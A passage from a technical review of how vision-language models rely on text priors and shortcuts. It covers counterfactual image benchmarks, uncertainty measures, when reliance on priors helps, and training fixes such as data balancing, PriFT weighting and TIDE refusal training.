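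Overall accuracy can also stay the same because it rises on some kinds of questions and falls on others. On Perception Test, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0% on questions about semantics and rose from 41.5% to 45.0% on questions about memory. Shin and colleagues tested five further benchmarks, and accuracy with the video rose on four of them, in one case from 41.3% to 53.1%. Text-only accuracy rose on all five, by between 4.0 and 13.5 points. Perception Test is the clearest example of a gain that failed to transfer, but it isn't typical of the six benchmarks.

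A drop in accuracy on new data is not enough to identify a shortcut, because fine-tuning can also make a model forget skills that the new data require. High accuracy does not rule out a shortcut either, since the new data may contain the same regularity as the training data. VQA-CP avoided this second problem by deliberately changing which answers were frequent, but that requires knowing the regularity. When the regularity is unknown, testing on several unrelated datasets is safer than testing on only one.

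### Swapped and edited evidence

A counterfactual input changes the evidence but keeps the question the same. For the video questions, playing a clip backwards would often work. A cup that moved up now moves down, the four answer options stay the same, and a model that uses the motion should change its answer. It's best to count a pair as correct only if the model gets both clips right, because a model that always answers "up" would get one clip right in every pair.

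Edited images can also expose failures that withholding the image would miss, such as the one on CounterCount's four-eared rabbits. Alzahrani and colleagues gave each question four options, with the wrong ones balanced around the usual and the edited number. Random errors would land on the usual number about a third of the time, but the models' errors landed on it 77% of the time. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed but only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of accuracy on edited ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited images, well below the 64.6% of the open model Gemma-4-31B.

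*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extended the approach beyond counting with a benchmark called PriVE-Bench. Its 1,469 edited images include objects with a part missing, altered logos, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI scan than the tissue around it. Sun, Tu and colleagues sorted answers into correct, biased (matching what one would normally expect) and other. GPT-5 was right on 78.3% of the ordinary images and 46.7% of the edited ones, where 51.3% of its answers were biased. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 31.6%.

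Two features of the design raise these numbers. The question about the image follows a reminder of what is normal, so Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. Also, the only clear wrong answer to a yes/no question is the biased one, so the question format accounts for part of the high share of biased errors. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes/no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes". They also tested a prompt with the opposite effect, a warning that some images were digitally altered, which raised average accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points. Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the prompts are similar.

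ViSiP-Bench tests each model against its own prior, because priors differ between models. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that different models' text-only answers agree less than 80% of the time, and that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in earlier benchmarks correctly without an image. They collected 4,500 questions about images of unusual but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. Each model first answers without the image, and this answer counts as its prior. They drop the questions it already gets right and measure how often it repeats its first answer once it has the image. GPT-5.5 did so on 26.0% of the remaining questions and was right on 69.9%. About 87% of its errors were therefore repetitions, compared with a third if it had chosen among the wrong options at random. The 21 open models repeated their first answers on between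 30.0% and 72.1% of questions.

Ma and colleagues conclude that this does not improve with scale, but their own averages mostly suggest that it does. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate falls steadily from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion. Their conclusion fits better for some categories of question, where the larger models had no consistent advantage. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited images also rises with model size in every open model family except Gemma-3.

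Letting four models think before answering raised their accuracy on CounterCount's edited images by an average of 3.8 points, but prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on ViSiP-Bench from 51.3% to 43.1%. The models and methods were different, so it is hard to say which result is more general. Either way, a comparison between a base and a fine-tuned model should use the same reasoning settings for both.

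When a model's answer doesn't reflect an edit to the image, the model may not have perceived the change, or it may have perceived it and still answered from its expectation. People had almost no trouble with CounterCount's edited images, so the changes are visible, but that doesn't prove a VLM's vision encoder detects them. Sun and colleagues tried enlarging the relevant region. Zooming in raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, which suggests the model had partly failed to see the detail. Only one of the six open models improved with either a crop or a zoomed view, and by just half a point.

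Follow-up questions are another way to separate the two explanations. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", given a picture of women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. Four models sometimes gave the same wrong word, such as "volleyball", with and without the picture. In those cases, they still confirmed 64% to 93% of the time that soccer was being played, but rejected the idea that the women were playing volleyball only 16% to 30% of the time. Fang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right evidence but fail to exclude the misleading cue. However, the right answer is always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a general tendency to say "yes" could explain much of the pattern.

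Most of these tests need a short answer that can be marked right or wrong, but radiology reports are long free text, and a model may write a fluent, plausible one while making little use of the scan. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini et al., 2026) compared the quality of models' reports with their spatial grounding, which is how well the reports are tied to the right regions of the image. The models with the best reports did not necessarily have the best grounding, so the usual quality scores cannot replace a test that checks regions.

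All of these benchmarks tested finished models. To find out whether a particular round of SFT caused a failure, researchers also have to run the same edited inputs on the model from before that round.

### Uncertainty with and without the evidence

Accuracy records only which option the model puts first. The entropy of its probabilities over the options shows how settled it is. If the model gives option $o$ the probability $p(o)$, the entropy is

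$$H = -\sum_o p(o) \ln p(o)$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, at 1.39 nats for four options and 1.10 for three. Without the video, the base model's entropy on Something-Something v2 was 1.04 nats, so it was fairly undecided. After SFT it was 0.22, about the entropy of a model that gives one option 96% and divides the rest evenly. But the fine-tuned model was right only half the time without the video, so it was far too confident.

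Shin and colleagues infer that the model's confidence comes from the text and that little is left for the video to resolve, but the second inference doesn't fit the accuracy figures well. Adding the video raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.6%, so it must have changed many answers that the model had been confident about. Entropy doesn't measure such changes, because it is equally low before and after a switch from one confident answer to another. SFT may also have made the model more confident on every input, with or without a video, in which case low entropy would be weak evidence that the confidence comes from the text. The low entropy does show that the fine-tuned model gives almost no sign that the video is missing. The same is true on Perception Test, where its text-only entropy was 0.37 nats even though its accuracy was barely above chance.

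The measure that Ma and colleagues call visual information gain captures such a switch, because it follows the probability of the correct answer. With $p_V$ for that probability when the model has the image and $p_B$ when it does not, the measure is, apart from a small constant that keeps it finite,

$$\mathrm{VIG} = \ln \frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} - \ln \frac{p_B}{1 - p_B}$$

If the image raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the gain is 5.9. A further rise from 0.95 to 0.9999 adds 6.3 without changing any answer, so a high average gain can reflect extreme confidence more than frequent use of the image. InternVL3-78B had a higher average gain than InternVL3.5-38B (12.8 against 10.1), but it also repeated its text-only answer on more questions (37.0% against 30.0%). The measure also requires the model's probabilities, and Ma and colleagues could not calculate it for the three proprietary models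 they tested.

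## When reliance on a prior is a fault

Relying on a prior can be sensible. When a photograph is blurred or a scan is ambiguous, knowing what is usual improves the answer. It is worth checking whether a measured reliance does harm before correcting it.

### A base rate that helps, then misleads

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence $E$ by multiplying odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{green} \mid E)}{P(\text{yellow} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{green})}{P(E \mid \text{yellow})} \times \frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{yellow})}$$

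Suppose again that 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest green, and that a photograph is so blurred that a model reads either colour correctly only 80% of the time. If the banana looks green, the evidence favours green by 4 to 1. The prior odds of green are 1 to 19, so the combined odds are 4 to 19, a probability of only 17%, and the best answer is still "yellow". If the photograph is clear and the model reads it correctly 99% of the time, the evidence favours green by 99 to 1. The combined odds are then 99 to 19, a probability of 84%, and the best answer is "green".

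Now suppose the model moves from a shop to a warehouse where the fruit arrives unripe and 90% of it is green, but keeps the shop's base rate. This is how often three ways of answering would be right:

| | Shop, blurred | Shop, clear | Warehouse, blurred | Warehouse, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading alone | 80% | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Combine it with the shop's base rate | 95% | 99% | 10% | 99% |
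| Always answer "yellow" | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

On blurred photographs, using the base rate raises the score by 15 points in the shop and lowers it by 70 in the warehouse. On clear photographs, it makes no difference in either place. In the shop, a model that ignores the image does as well on blurred photographs as one that follows Bayes' rule, so only clear photographs show the difference between the two models.

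For any measured reliance, this suggests checking whether the regularity holds where the model will be used and whether strong enough evidence still changes the model's answer. Text-only accuracy measures neither, because it shows only how well the model does without the evidence.

### Whether the regularity holds in use

If the regularity holds, removing it can make a model worse. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) notes that when the proper features are noisy, as with the blurred bananas, even the best possible model needs the spurious ones. It also shows that removing spurious features can lower accuracy even without such noise, and that the test distribution determines whether removal helps.

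According to *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (2022), methods that improve results on VQA-CP usually over-correct the prior and so lower accuracy on VQA v2, where the answers common in training are also common in testing. Corrections can also make models refuse to answer questions about perfectly good images.

A benchmark can also make a prior look more useful than it is. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023), strongly reducing the influence of the language prior hurt performance on ARO-Flickr, a test of matching captions to images. The wrong captions in ARO-Flickr are unnatural sentences, which a model can reject without the image. Reducing the prior tended to help on SugarCrepe, where the wrong captions are realistic. Few users will ask a model to choose between a sensible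 caption and an unnatural one, so the ARO-Flickr result is a poor reason to keep the prior.

### Whether the evidence still changes the answer

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, treats a spurious feature as harmful when the feature is enough to make a classifier predict a class whose object is absent. People also use context, so a classifier isn't necessarily at fault for giving the background some weight. Tests with edited images need clearly visible edits, because keeping the usual answer may be correct when the edit is faint.

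There is some evidence that VLMs combine sources roughly as Bayes' rule would. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four VLMs an image and a text passage that supported different answers. They blurred the image, replaced words in the passage, or did both. They then modelled the log-odds $s$ between the two answers as a sum:

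$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, measured separately, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when given neither. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ on inputs with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict the results when both were degraded. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variance, but only 48% to 72% with both weights fixed at 1, as Bayes' rule requires if the sources are independent. So the models combined the evidence in roughly the form Bayes' rule gives, but with the wrong weights.

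Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied conflicts between an image and the model's own expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. Across eleven open VLMs, a clearer image and a weaker prior each made the model more likely to give the answer shown in the image, and the two effects added in log-odds, which is a sensible way to weigh them. But even with undegraded images, the models gave the expected answer in 18% to 36% of the conflicts. The two effects explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so the additive rule predicts individual answers poorly.

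Letting a prior override a clear image is a fault even if the prior is usually right, because the exceptions may be the cases that matter. A model that calls every scan normal could be accurate in a healthy population but useless for finding tumours. If the vision encoder missed the detail, however, the model may be right to rely on its prior, and improving the encoder would help more than weakening the prior.

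### Weighting the loss towards the pretrained prior

Some researchers deliberately strengthen the role of the pretrained prior in SFT. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, start from the finding that SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored outputs. Demonstrations contain tokens that the model itself would rarely have produced. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on exactly these tokens, and Wang and colleagues argue that fitting them can cause overfitting and distort what the model already knows. PriFT therefore gives each token's loss a weight $m_t$:

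$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The weight depends on how well the reference model, the frozen copy from before SFT, supports the demonstrated token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. There are two variants:

- PriFT-prob uses the probability that the frozen copy gives to the token as the weight.
- PriFT-mass adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the demonstrated one, including that token itself. If the total is at least 0.5, the token counts fully, and otherwise training skips it.

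Suppose the frozen copy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If the demonstration uses the second token, PriFT-prob gives it a weight of 0.35. PriFT-mass adds 0.35 and 0.20 to get 0.55, so it keeps the token at full weight, but it would skip the third token. PriFT-mass exists because weighting by raw probability favours easy tokens, such as function words and formatting, over the harder ones that may carry the knowledge.

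Freezing the copy keeps the token weights fixed during training. An earlier method, DFT, uses the same weighting formula as PriFT-prob but applies it to the model being trained, so tokens that start out likely get larger updates and become even likelier at the expense of other tokens. On mathematics problems, switching to the frozen copy raised the share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 53.9% to 68.6%.

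Wang and colleagues compared PriFT with ordinary SFT and several other weighting methods:

| | Before SFT | Ordinary SFT | Best other weighting method | PriFT-prob | PriFT-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average accuracy over 16 attempts | 21.0% | 23.5% | 36.7% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| Mathematics, solved at least once in 16 | 64.1% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| Code (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 51.8% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 55.3% | 55.2% |
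| Medical questions (LLaMA-2-7B) | 31.4% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 38.1% | 42.0% |

Part of PriFT's advantage is that it harms the model less than ordinary SFT does. Ordinary SFT made the code model worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, average accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.5% with ordinary SFT and to 18.8% with PriFT-mass, so not fine-tuning the model would have been best.

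One of their smaller experiments also fits poorly with the idea that weakly supported tokens do the harm. With 10,000 medical examples, accuracy was 33.4% after ordinary SFT, 30.6% after training on only the better-supported half of the tokens, and 35.7% after training on only the less-supported half. Perhaps the less-supported tokens contained much of the medical knowledge the model lacked. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that losses favouring already likely tokens suit tasks where the base model is strong, while losses that push harder on unlikely tokens suit tasks where it is weak.

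PriFT mostly concerns a different prior from Chen and Li's penalty on shortcuts. PriFT measures how likely the frozen copy finds the demonstrated token given the whole input, while the penalty concerns how likely the answer is without the image. If the frozen copy interprets photographs well, it gives "green" a high probability when shown a photograph of a green banana, so PriFT barely reduces that example's influence on training.

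The two approaches do conflict when the frozen copy ignores the evidence. If it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 and "green" 0.05 whatever the photograph shows, PriFT-prob reduces the training signal from each green banana to a twentieth of its usual strength, and PriFT-mass skips the word "green" entirely. Yet these are the examples that could teach the model to use the image. Wang and colleagues tested PriFT only on text and left tasks with weaker prior support to future work. For a VLM with a known shortcut, it would be sensible to exempt examples that contradict the shortcut from PriFT's weighting.

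### When earlier training helps

Pretraining also gives a model skills that can help it use evidence. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, pretrained language models on different mixtures of text before adding a vision encoder. The models' later performance on visual questions improved as the share of text about code, mathematics and science rose to about 75%. On reasoning-heavy tasks, the trend was nearly the same with three different vision encoders. A correction that simply moved a VLM away from its language model could lose some of this ability.

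Their experiment with instruction tuning without images is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues first trained on the questions and answers alone, then carried out the normal tuning with images. They tried this on two models whose language models had learned from different text mixtures:

| | First model, normal tuning | First model, text-only stage added | Second model, normal tuning | Second model, text-only stage added |
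|---|---|---|---|---|
| General visual questions | 46.9 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Charts and text in images | 21.5 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Spatial and other visual tasks | 46.3 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.6 |

Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. The model may learn the format of the task first, which leaves the later stage free to teach vision. It may also learn to answer from language alone, which they call a shortcut. The shortcut seems to have played a part, because accuracy rose most on knowledge questions and fell on tasks that require reading the image. The text-only stage was also extra training, which could account for some of the gain. Han and colleagues advise against making this stage standard practice, since a model should detect when an image is missing.

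Prior training can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell dogs from cats on a set of images in which 95% of the cats but 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. One already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, relied more on other features of the animal. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned the features needed to tell them apart.

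Pretraining isn't always enough. The same pretrained architecture still learned to use the background as a shortcut on Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds in training appear against water. In testing, it recognised 93% of waterbirds against water but only 47% of those against land, although ImageNet contains many birds too. Pretraining seems to help when it makes the right feature easier to learn than the shortcut, and a developer can't assume that it has done so.

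### Age in medical images

In medicine, a useful prior is especially hard to tell from a shortcut, because a patient's age can predict a disease and the effects of ageing can look like that disease in an image. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) examined six vision models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Removing information about age and sex from the models' internal features made disease predictions worse in all 12 combinations of model and task. This could be because the classifier had been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut, or because the removal also took away real signs of disease that resemble ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap.

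To distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. Sharma then retrained the classifier, removed the age and sex information again, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. A drop caused by a shortcut should disappear in this test, but one caused by an overlap should remain.

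The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09 on PAPILA, a set of 420 eyes. PAPILA was too small to match on both age and sex, but with 79 pairs matched on age alone, the drop was no longer detectable. In the other tasks, after matching on both, no drop exceeded 0.005, about the smallest effect the test can detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 results.

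The matched test could miss a real overlap, though. When Sharma artificially made diseased eyes look older to one model, removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.125 on all patients, but the matched test showed a drop of only 0.007. The classifier had rebuilt much of the lost signal from related features. The results therefore show that age and sex explain much of the original loss, but are weaker evidence that biology contributes nothing.

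Calling the use of age a shortcut also doesn't settle whether it is a fault. Matching on age removes every benefit of knowing that older people have more glaucoma, even when the base rate is correct. In PAPILA, the healthy people are younger than the patients, so a classifier trained on it may raise many false alarms in a clinic where the healthy people are also old. Even where the base rate is right, a doctor who already takes age into account could count it twice by relying on the classifier.

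Fine-tuning increased the dependence on age without visibly changing overall performance. Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, three times on PAPILA. AUC was 0.826 before and between 0.827 and 0.837 afterwards. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On age-matched eyes, AUC fell from about 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74, so the model was worse at telling diseased from healthy eyes in people of the same age.

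On ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 images and a weaker link between age and glaucoma, fine-tuning raised AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain held on age-matched eyes. Because the two datasets differ in both size and the strength of that link, the comparison cannot show which difference caused the model to rely more on the shortcut.

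## Changing the training data

A developer who decides that a shortcut is harmful can start by changing the training data. The choice of examples determines how much the loss rises when a model ignores the evidence, and the developer can change them without changing the rest of the training procedure.

### Removing examples that don't need the image

The simplest correction is to delete the examples that the model can already answer without the image. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, use a graded version. They score each example by how much the image $v$ lowers the model's loss on the demonstrated answer $y$ to instruction $x$:

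$$S = \ln p_\theta(y \mid x, v) - \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the model's probabilities were the true ones, the average score over a dataset would equal the conditional mutual information. A question about whether a cow's horn was large or small scored 0.21, and a request to describe regions given only by coordinates scored 3.47. A negative score often indicates a wrong label. For example, a picture of a room with the question "Is it outdoors?" and the answer "yes" scored −1.21.

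Dong and colleagues dropped examples that scored zero or less, grouped the rest by the content of the question and kept the highest-scoring examples in each group. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 15% of its usual 665,000 examples. The model averaged 100.2% of the performance of full training across ten benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for a random 15%. Selection and training together took 23 GPU-hours instead of 76. This is good evidence that filtering saves computation, but it doesn't show that the model relied less on text, because the benchmarks all supplied the images.

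A filter based on the current model leaves in any regularity the model has not yet learned. This is how a shortcut could form on Shin and colleagues' filtered questions.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much such a filter can miss. They fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating the parts until they had scored every question. Before this training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the image. A blind filter would treat the two as equally sound. After training, the model scored 39.1% on VSI-Bench and 29.5% on MMStar. Some of the regularities in the benchmarks were simple. More than half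 of VSI-Bench's counting answers were "2", and in another benchmark, CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions, showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the text did not improve its score. Filtering with the base model suits a dataset like this better, because the answers come mostly from the pretrained prior.

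A developer could apply the same cross-validation to a training set and delete the examples that the text-only model gets right. Brown and colleagues tried pruning only on benchmarks. For VSI-Bench, they wrote filters by hand, using statistics of the answers, and removed 54% of the questions. Without the video, a video model fine-tuned on similar questions scored 44.7 on the full benchmark and 32.0 on the pruned one. It had scored 20.3 on the pruned questions before fine-tuning, so removing more than half of the questions left much of the shortcut intact.

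Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can also create new regularities. Suppose 95 of 100 bananas are yellow and the base model expects yellow. A blind filter deletes the 95 yellow bananas and keeps the five green ones, so the question alone predicts "green" every time. This effect probably explains little of what Shin and colleagues found, because a model that had learned only to avoid the base model's guesses would have scored about 27% without the video, not 49.8%.

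### Balancing the answers

Balancing keeps the common examples and adds the ones that are missing. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of bananas and 100 of limes, each with a question about the fruit's colour. The developer gives every photograph a partner with the same question and the other colour:

| Question | Yellow, before | Green, before | Yellow, after | Green, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
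| What colour is the banana? | 95 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| What colour is the lime? | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Best accuracy without reading anything | 50% | | 50% | |
| Best accuracy from the question alone | 95% | | 50% | |

Before the pairing, a model could score 45 percentage points above chance by reading only the question. The pairing removes this advantage and raises the lowest loss a model can reach without the image from 0.199 nats to $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

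Pairing also strengthens the gradient when the model starts with a pretrained prior. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 for every banana, pairing raises the average gradient on the connection between pixels and answer from 0.095 to 0.5, the same as for a model with no prior.

Shin and colleagues argue that curating their data further would require naming the regularity behind the shortcut. This is true of most filters, but pairing works even if no one has identified the regularity. The two examples in a pair have identical text but different correct answers, so a model can't use the text to predict which of the two answers is right. For many of their clips, a developer could make the second example by reversing the video. With four options, though, a model could still learn from the text which two occur as answers, and score 50% without the video. Lowering that to 25% would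 require a clip for each option, in which that option is correct.

Balancing the answers can reduce accuracy when the original frequencies were correct. A model trained on the balanced set learns that half of all bananas are green, so its accuracy on blurred photographs in the shop would fall from 95% to 80%. Pairing by question also doesn't remove visual shortcuts. If the green bananas all hang on trees, a model can infer the colour from the leaves, and the developer would also have to balance the answers across backgrounds.

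### Adding counterfactual images

Suitable partners can be hard to find among real photographs, as the VQA v2 team discovered, so researchers make them. In an early version of this approach, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) hid the objects or words that mattered most to the answer. If the question was about a green tie, they masked the tie and trained the model to treat "not green" as the answer. Adding this to an existing method that changed the loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 6.5 points, to 58.95%. A plain model gained only about 1.5 points, from 39.7% to 41.2%.

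Image editors can now replace the evidence in an image instead of hiding it, so the edited image has a definite answer. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), a program recoloured objects such as strawberries while preserving their texture and shading. Three VLMs named the new colour correctly more than 80% of the time, so training on such images would probably teach them little. Edited counts can be much harder. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar number, such as the number of legs on an animal. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only six of the edited ones.

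*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous counterfactual images are difficult to generate. This may be because image generators also tend to produce familiar attributes and arrangements, although some candidate images failed inspection because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. For each multiple-choice question, a VLM picks a wrong option that one local edit to the image could make true and writes an instruction for that edit. An image editor makes the edit, and a VLM checks that the answer has changed while the rest of the scene has not. This process produced 2,959 pairs from 5,079 candidates.

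Ordinary SFT on the training portion barely helped, raising the share of test pairs for which Qwen3.5-4B answered both images correctly from 47.6% to 48.6%. This is weak evidence against counterfactual data, because training consisted of one pass over 2,365 pairs, or about 50 updates. But other methods did much better with the same number of examples. Sun, Ji and colleagues trained the model to match the probabilities of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself that also received a hint about the answer. With only the original images, this raised the share to 60.6%. Adding the second image of each pair did not help by itself (59.1%), but the share reached 65.8% when they also trained the model to match how the teacher's probabilities changed from one image to the other.

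Edited images may introduce a new shortcut, because a model could learn to answer with whatever looks edited. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B was right on 79.5% of the edited images and 62.0% of the originals, perhaps because an edit makes the relevant object conspicuous. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* guards against such cues by regenerating the ordinary images with the same image model. Sun, Ji and colleagues tested for the shortcut with questions unrelated to the edited region, and their full method raised accuracy on those questions too, from 59.9% to 73.6%.

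Training can also make a model rely too much on the image. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models a recoloured object and asked what colour most such objects are, the models answered correctly 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when the picture showed the usual colour. A counterfactual training set should therefore include some questions about what is generally true, whose answers stay the same when the image is edited.

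### Contrasting right and wrong images

Counterfactual pairs always contain a valid image, so they don't teach a model what to do without an image. Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. In theory, the first penalizes the model for ignoring the image, and the second teaches it to decline to answer when the evidence is missing or wrong.

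The theory for the first stage begins with how much an image $v$ raises the log-probability of the demonstrated answer $a$ to question $q$:

$$g(v) = \ln p_\theta(a \mid q, v) - \ln p_\theta(a \mid q, \text{no image})$$

The contrast loss compares the correct image $v_0$ with $K-1$ wrong ones:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\ln \frac{e^{g(v_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{g(v_k)}}$$

A model that ignores the image gives all $K$ images the same score, so its loss is $\ln K$, or 1.61 for five images. If a model instead gives the answer a probability of 0.9 with the correct image and 0.1 with each of four wrong ones, the loss is $-\ln(0.9/1.3)$, about 0.37.

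Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the image carries some information about the answer, a model that ignores the image cannot minimise the sum of cross-entropy and this contrast loss. Its cross-entropy is at least as high as that of the best model that uses the image, and its contrast loss stays at $\ln K$, while the best model's is lower.

The theorem also limits how much the contrast can help, because the loss cannot fall below $\ln K$ by more than the conditional mutual information. In the banana example, this information is only 0.199 nats, because most of the "wrong" photographs also show yellow bananas. So unless the developer gives the contrast a large weight, it adds little incentive to use the image in the same datasets where cross-entropy also provides little.

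In a preliminary study, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's projector directly on the contrast. Afterward, the correct image scored highest on 93.8% of a sample of training questions, up from 75.0%. But the model still gave mirage responses, which treat a blank or wrong image as valid evidence, on 71.8% of invalid inputs, down from 75.9%. The formula suggests this is because the no-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels, so the loss doesn't affect how the model responds to a blank image. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the minimum of the combined loss and doesn't cover mirages. The proof therefore gives developers little information about the failure TIDE is meant to fix.

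In practice, TIDE's first stage uses a different loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. It trains the projector to place the representation of each question closer to its own image than to four others, and it never uses the answers. On its own, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% in the main evaluation.

### Teaching the model to decline

TIDE's second stage uses 3,000 questions, each in four versions. The target is the usual answer when the image is valid and a statement that the image is blank when it is black. The other two versions use a wrong image, one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and one from a different domain, and their target states that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues train on all 12,000 examples with ordinary cross-entropy, using LoRA, which adds a small low-rank update to frozen weights.

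They tested the two stages on 1,000 new questions with ten models. They trained three of the models with several random seeds, for 15 runs in all. The mirage rate on invalid inputs fell in every run, from a range of 45.0% to 88.2% before training to a range of 2.9% to 18.1% after. On MMStar, which was not in TIDE's training data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while its accuracy on valid images stayed at about 56%. An AI judge scored the responses. In a check against human labels, it overestimated mirages, but the human labels also showed a large reduction, from 39.4% to 11.8%.

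The remaining failures are mostly on wrong images from the same domain. Averaged over four seeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another domain, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on images from the same domain. To reject the wrong X-ray, a model has to compare the image with the question, which it doesn't need to do to recognise a blank image.

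The training also makes the model refuse more often to answer questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused for 2.6% of valid images before training and for between 3.5% and 25.0% afterwards, depending on the seed. The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. One run of InternVL3-8B reached the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but refused for 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

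Developers can adjust this balance after training by lowering the score of the first token of a refusal. In one model, this cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Much of the difference between seeds therefore seems to come from how readily the model refuses, and less from how well it distinguishes valid images from invalid ones.

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the second stage alone on different subsets:

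| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, same domain | Mirages, other domain | False refusals | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
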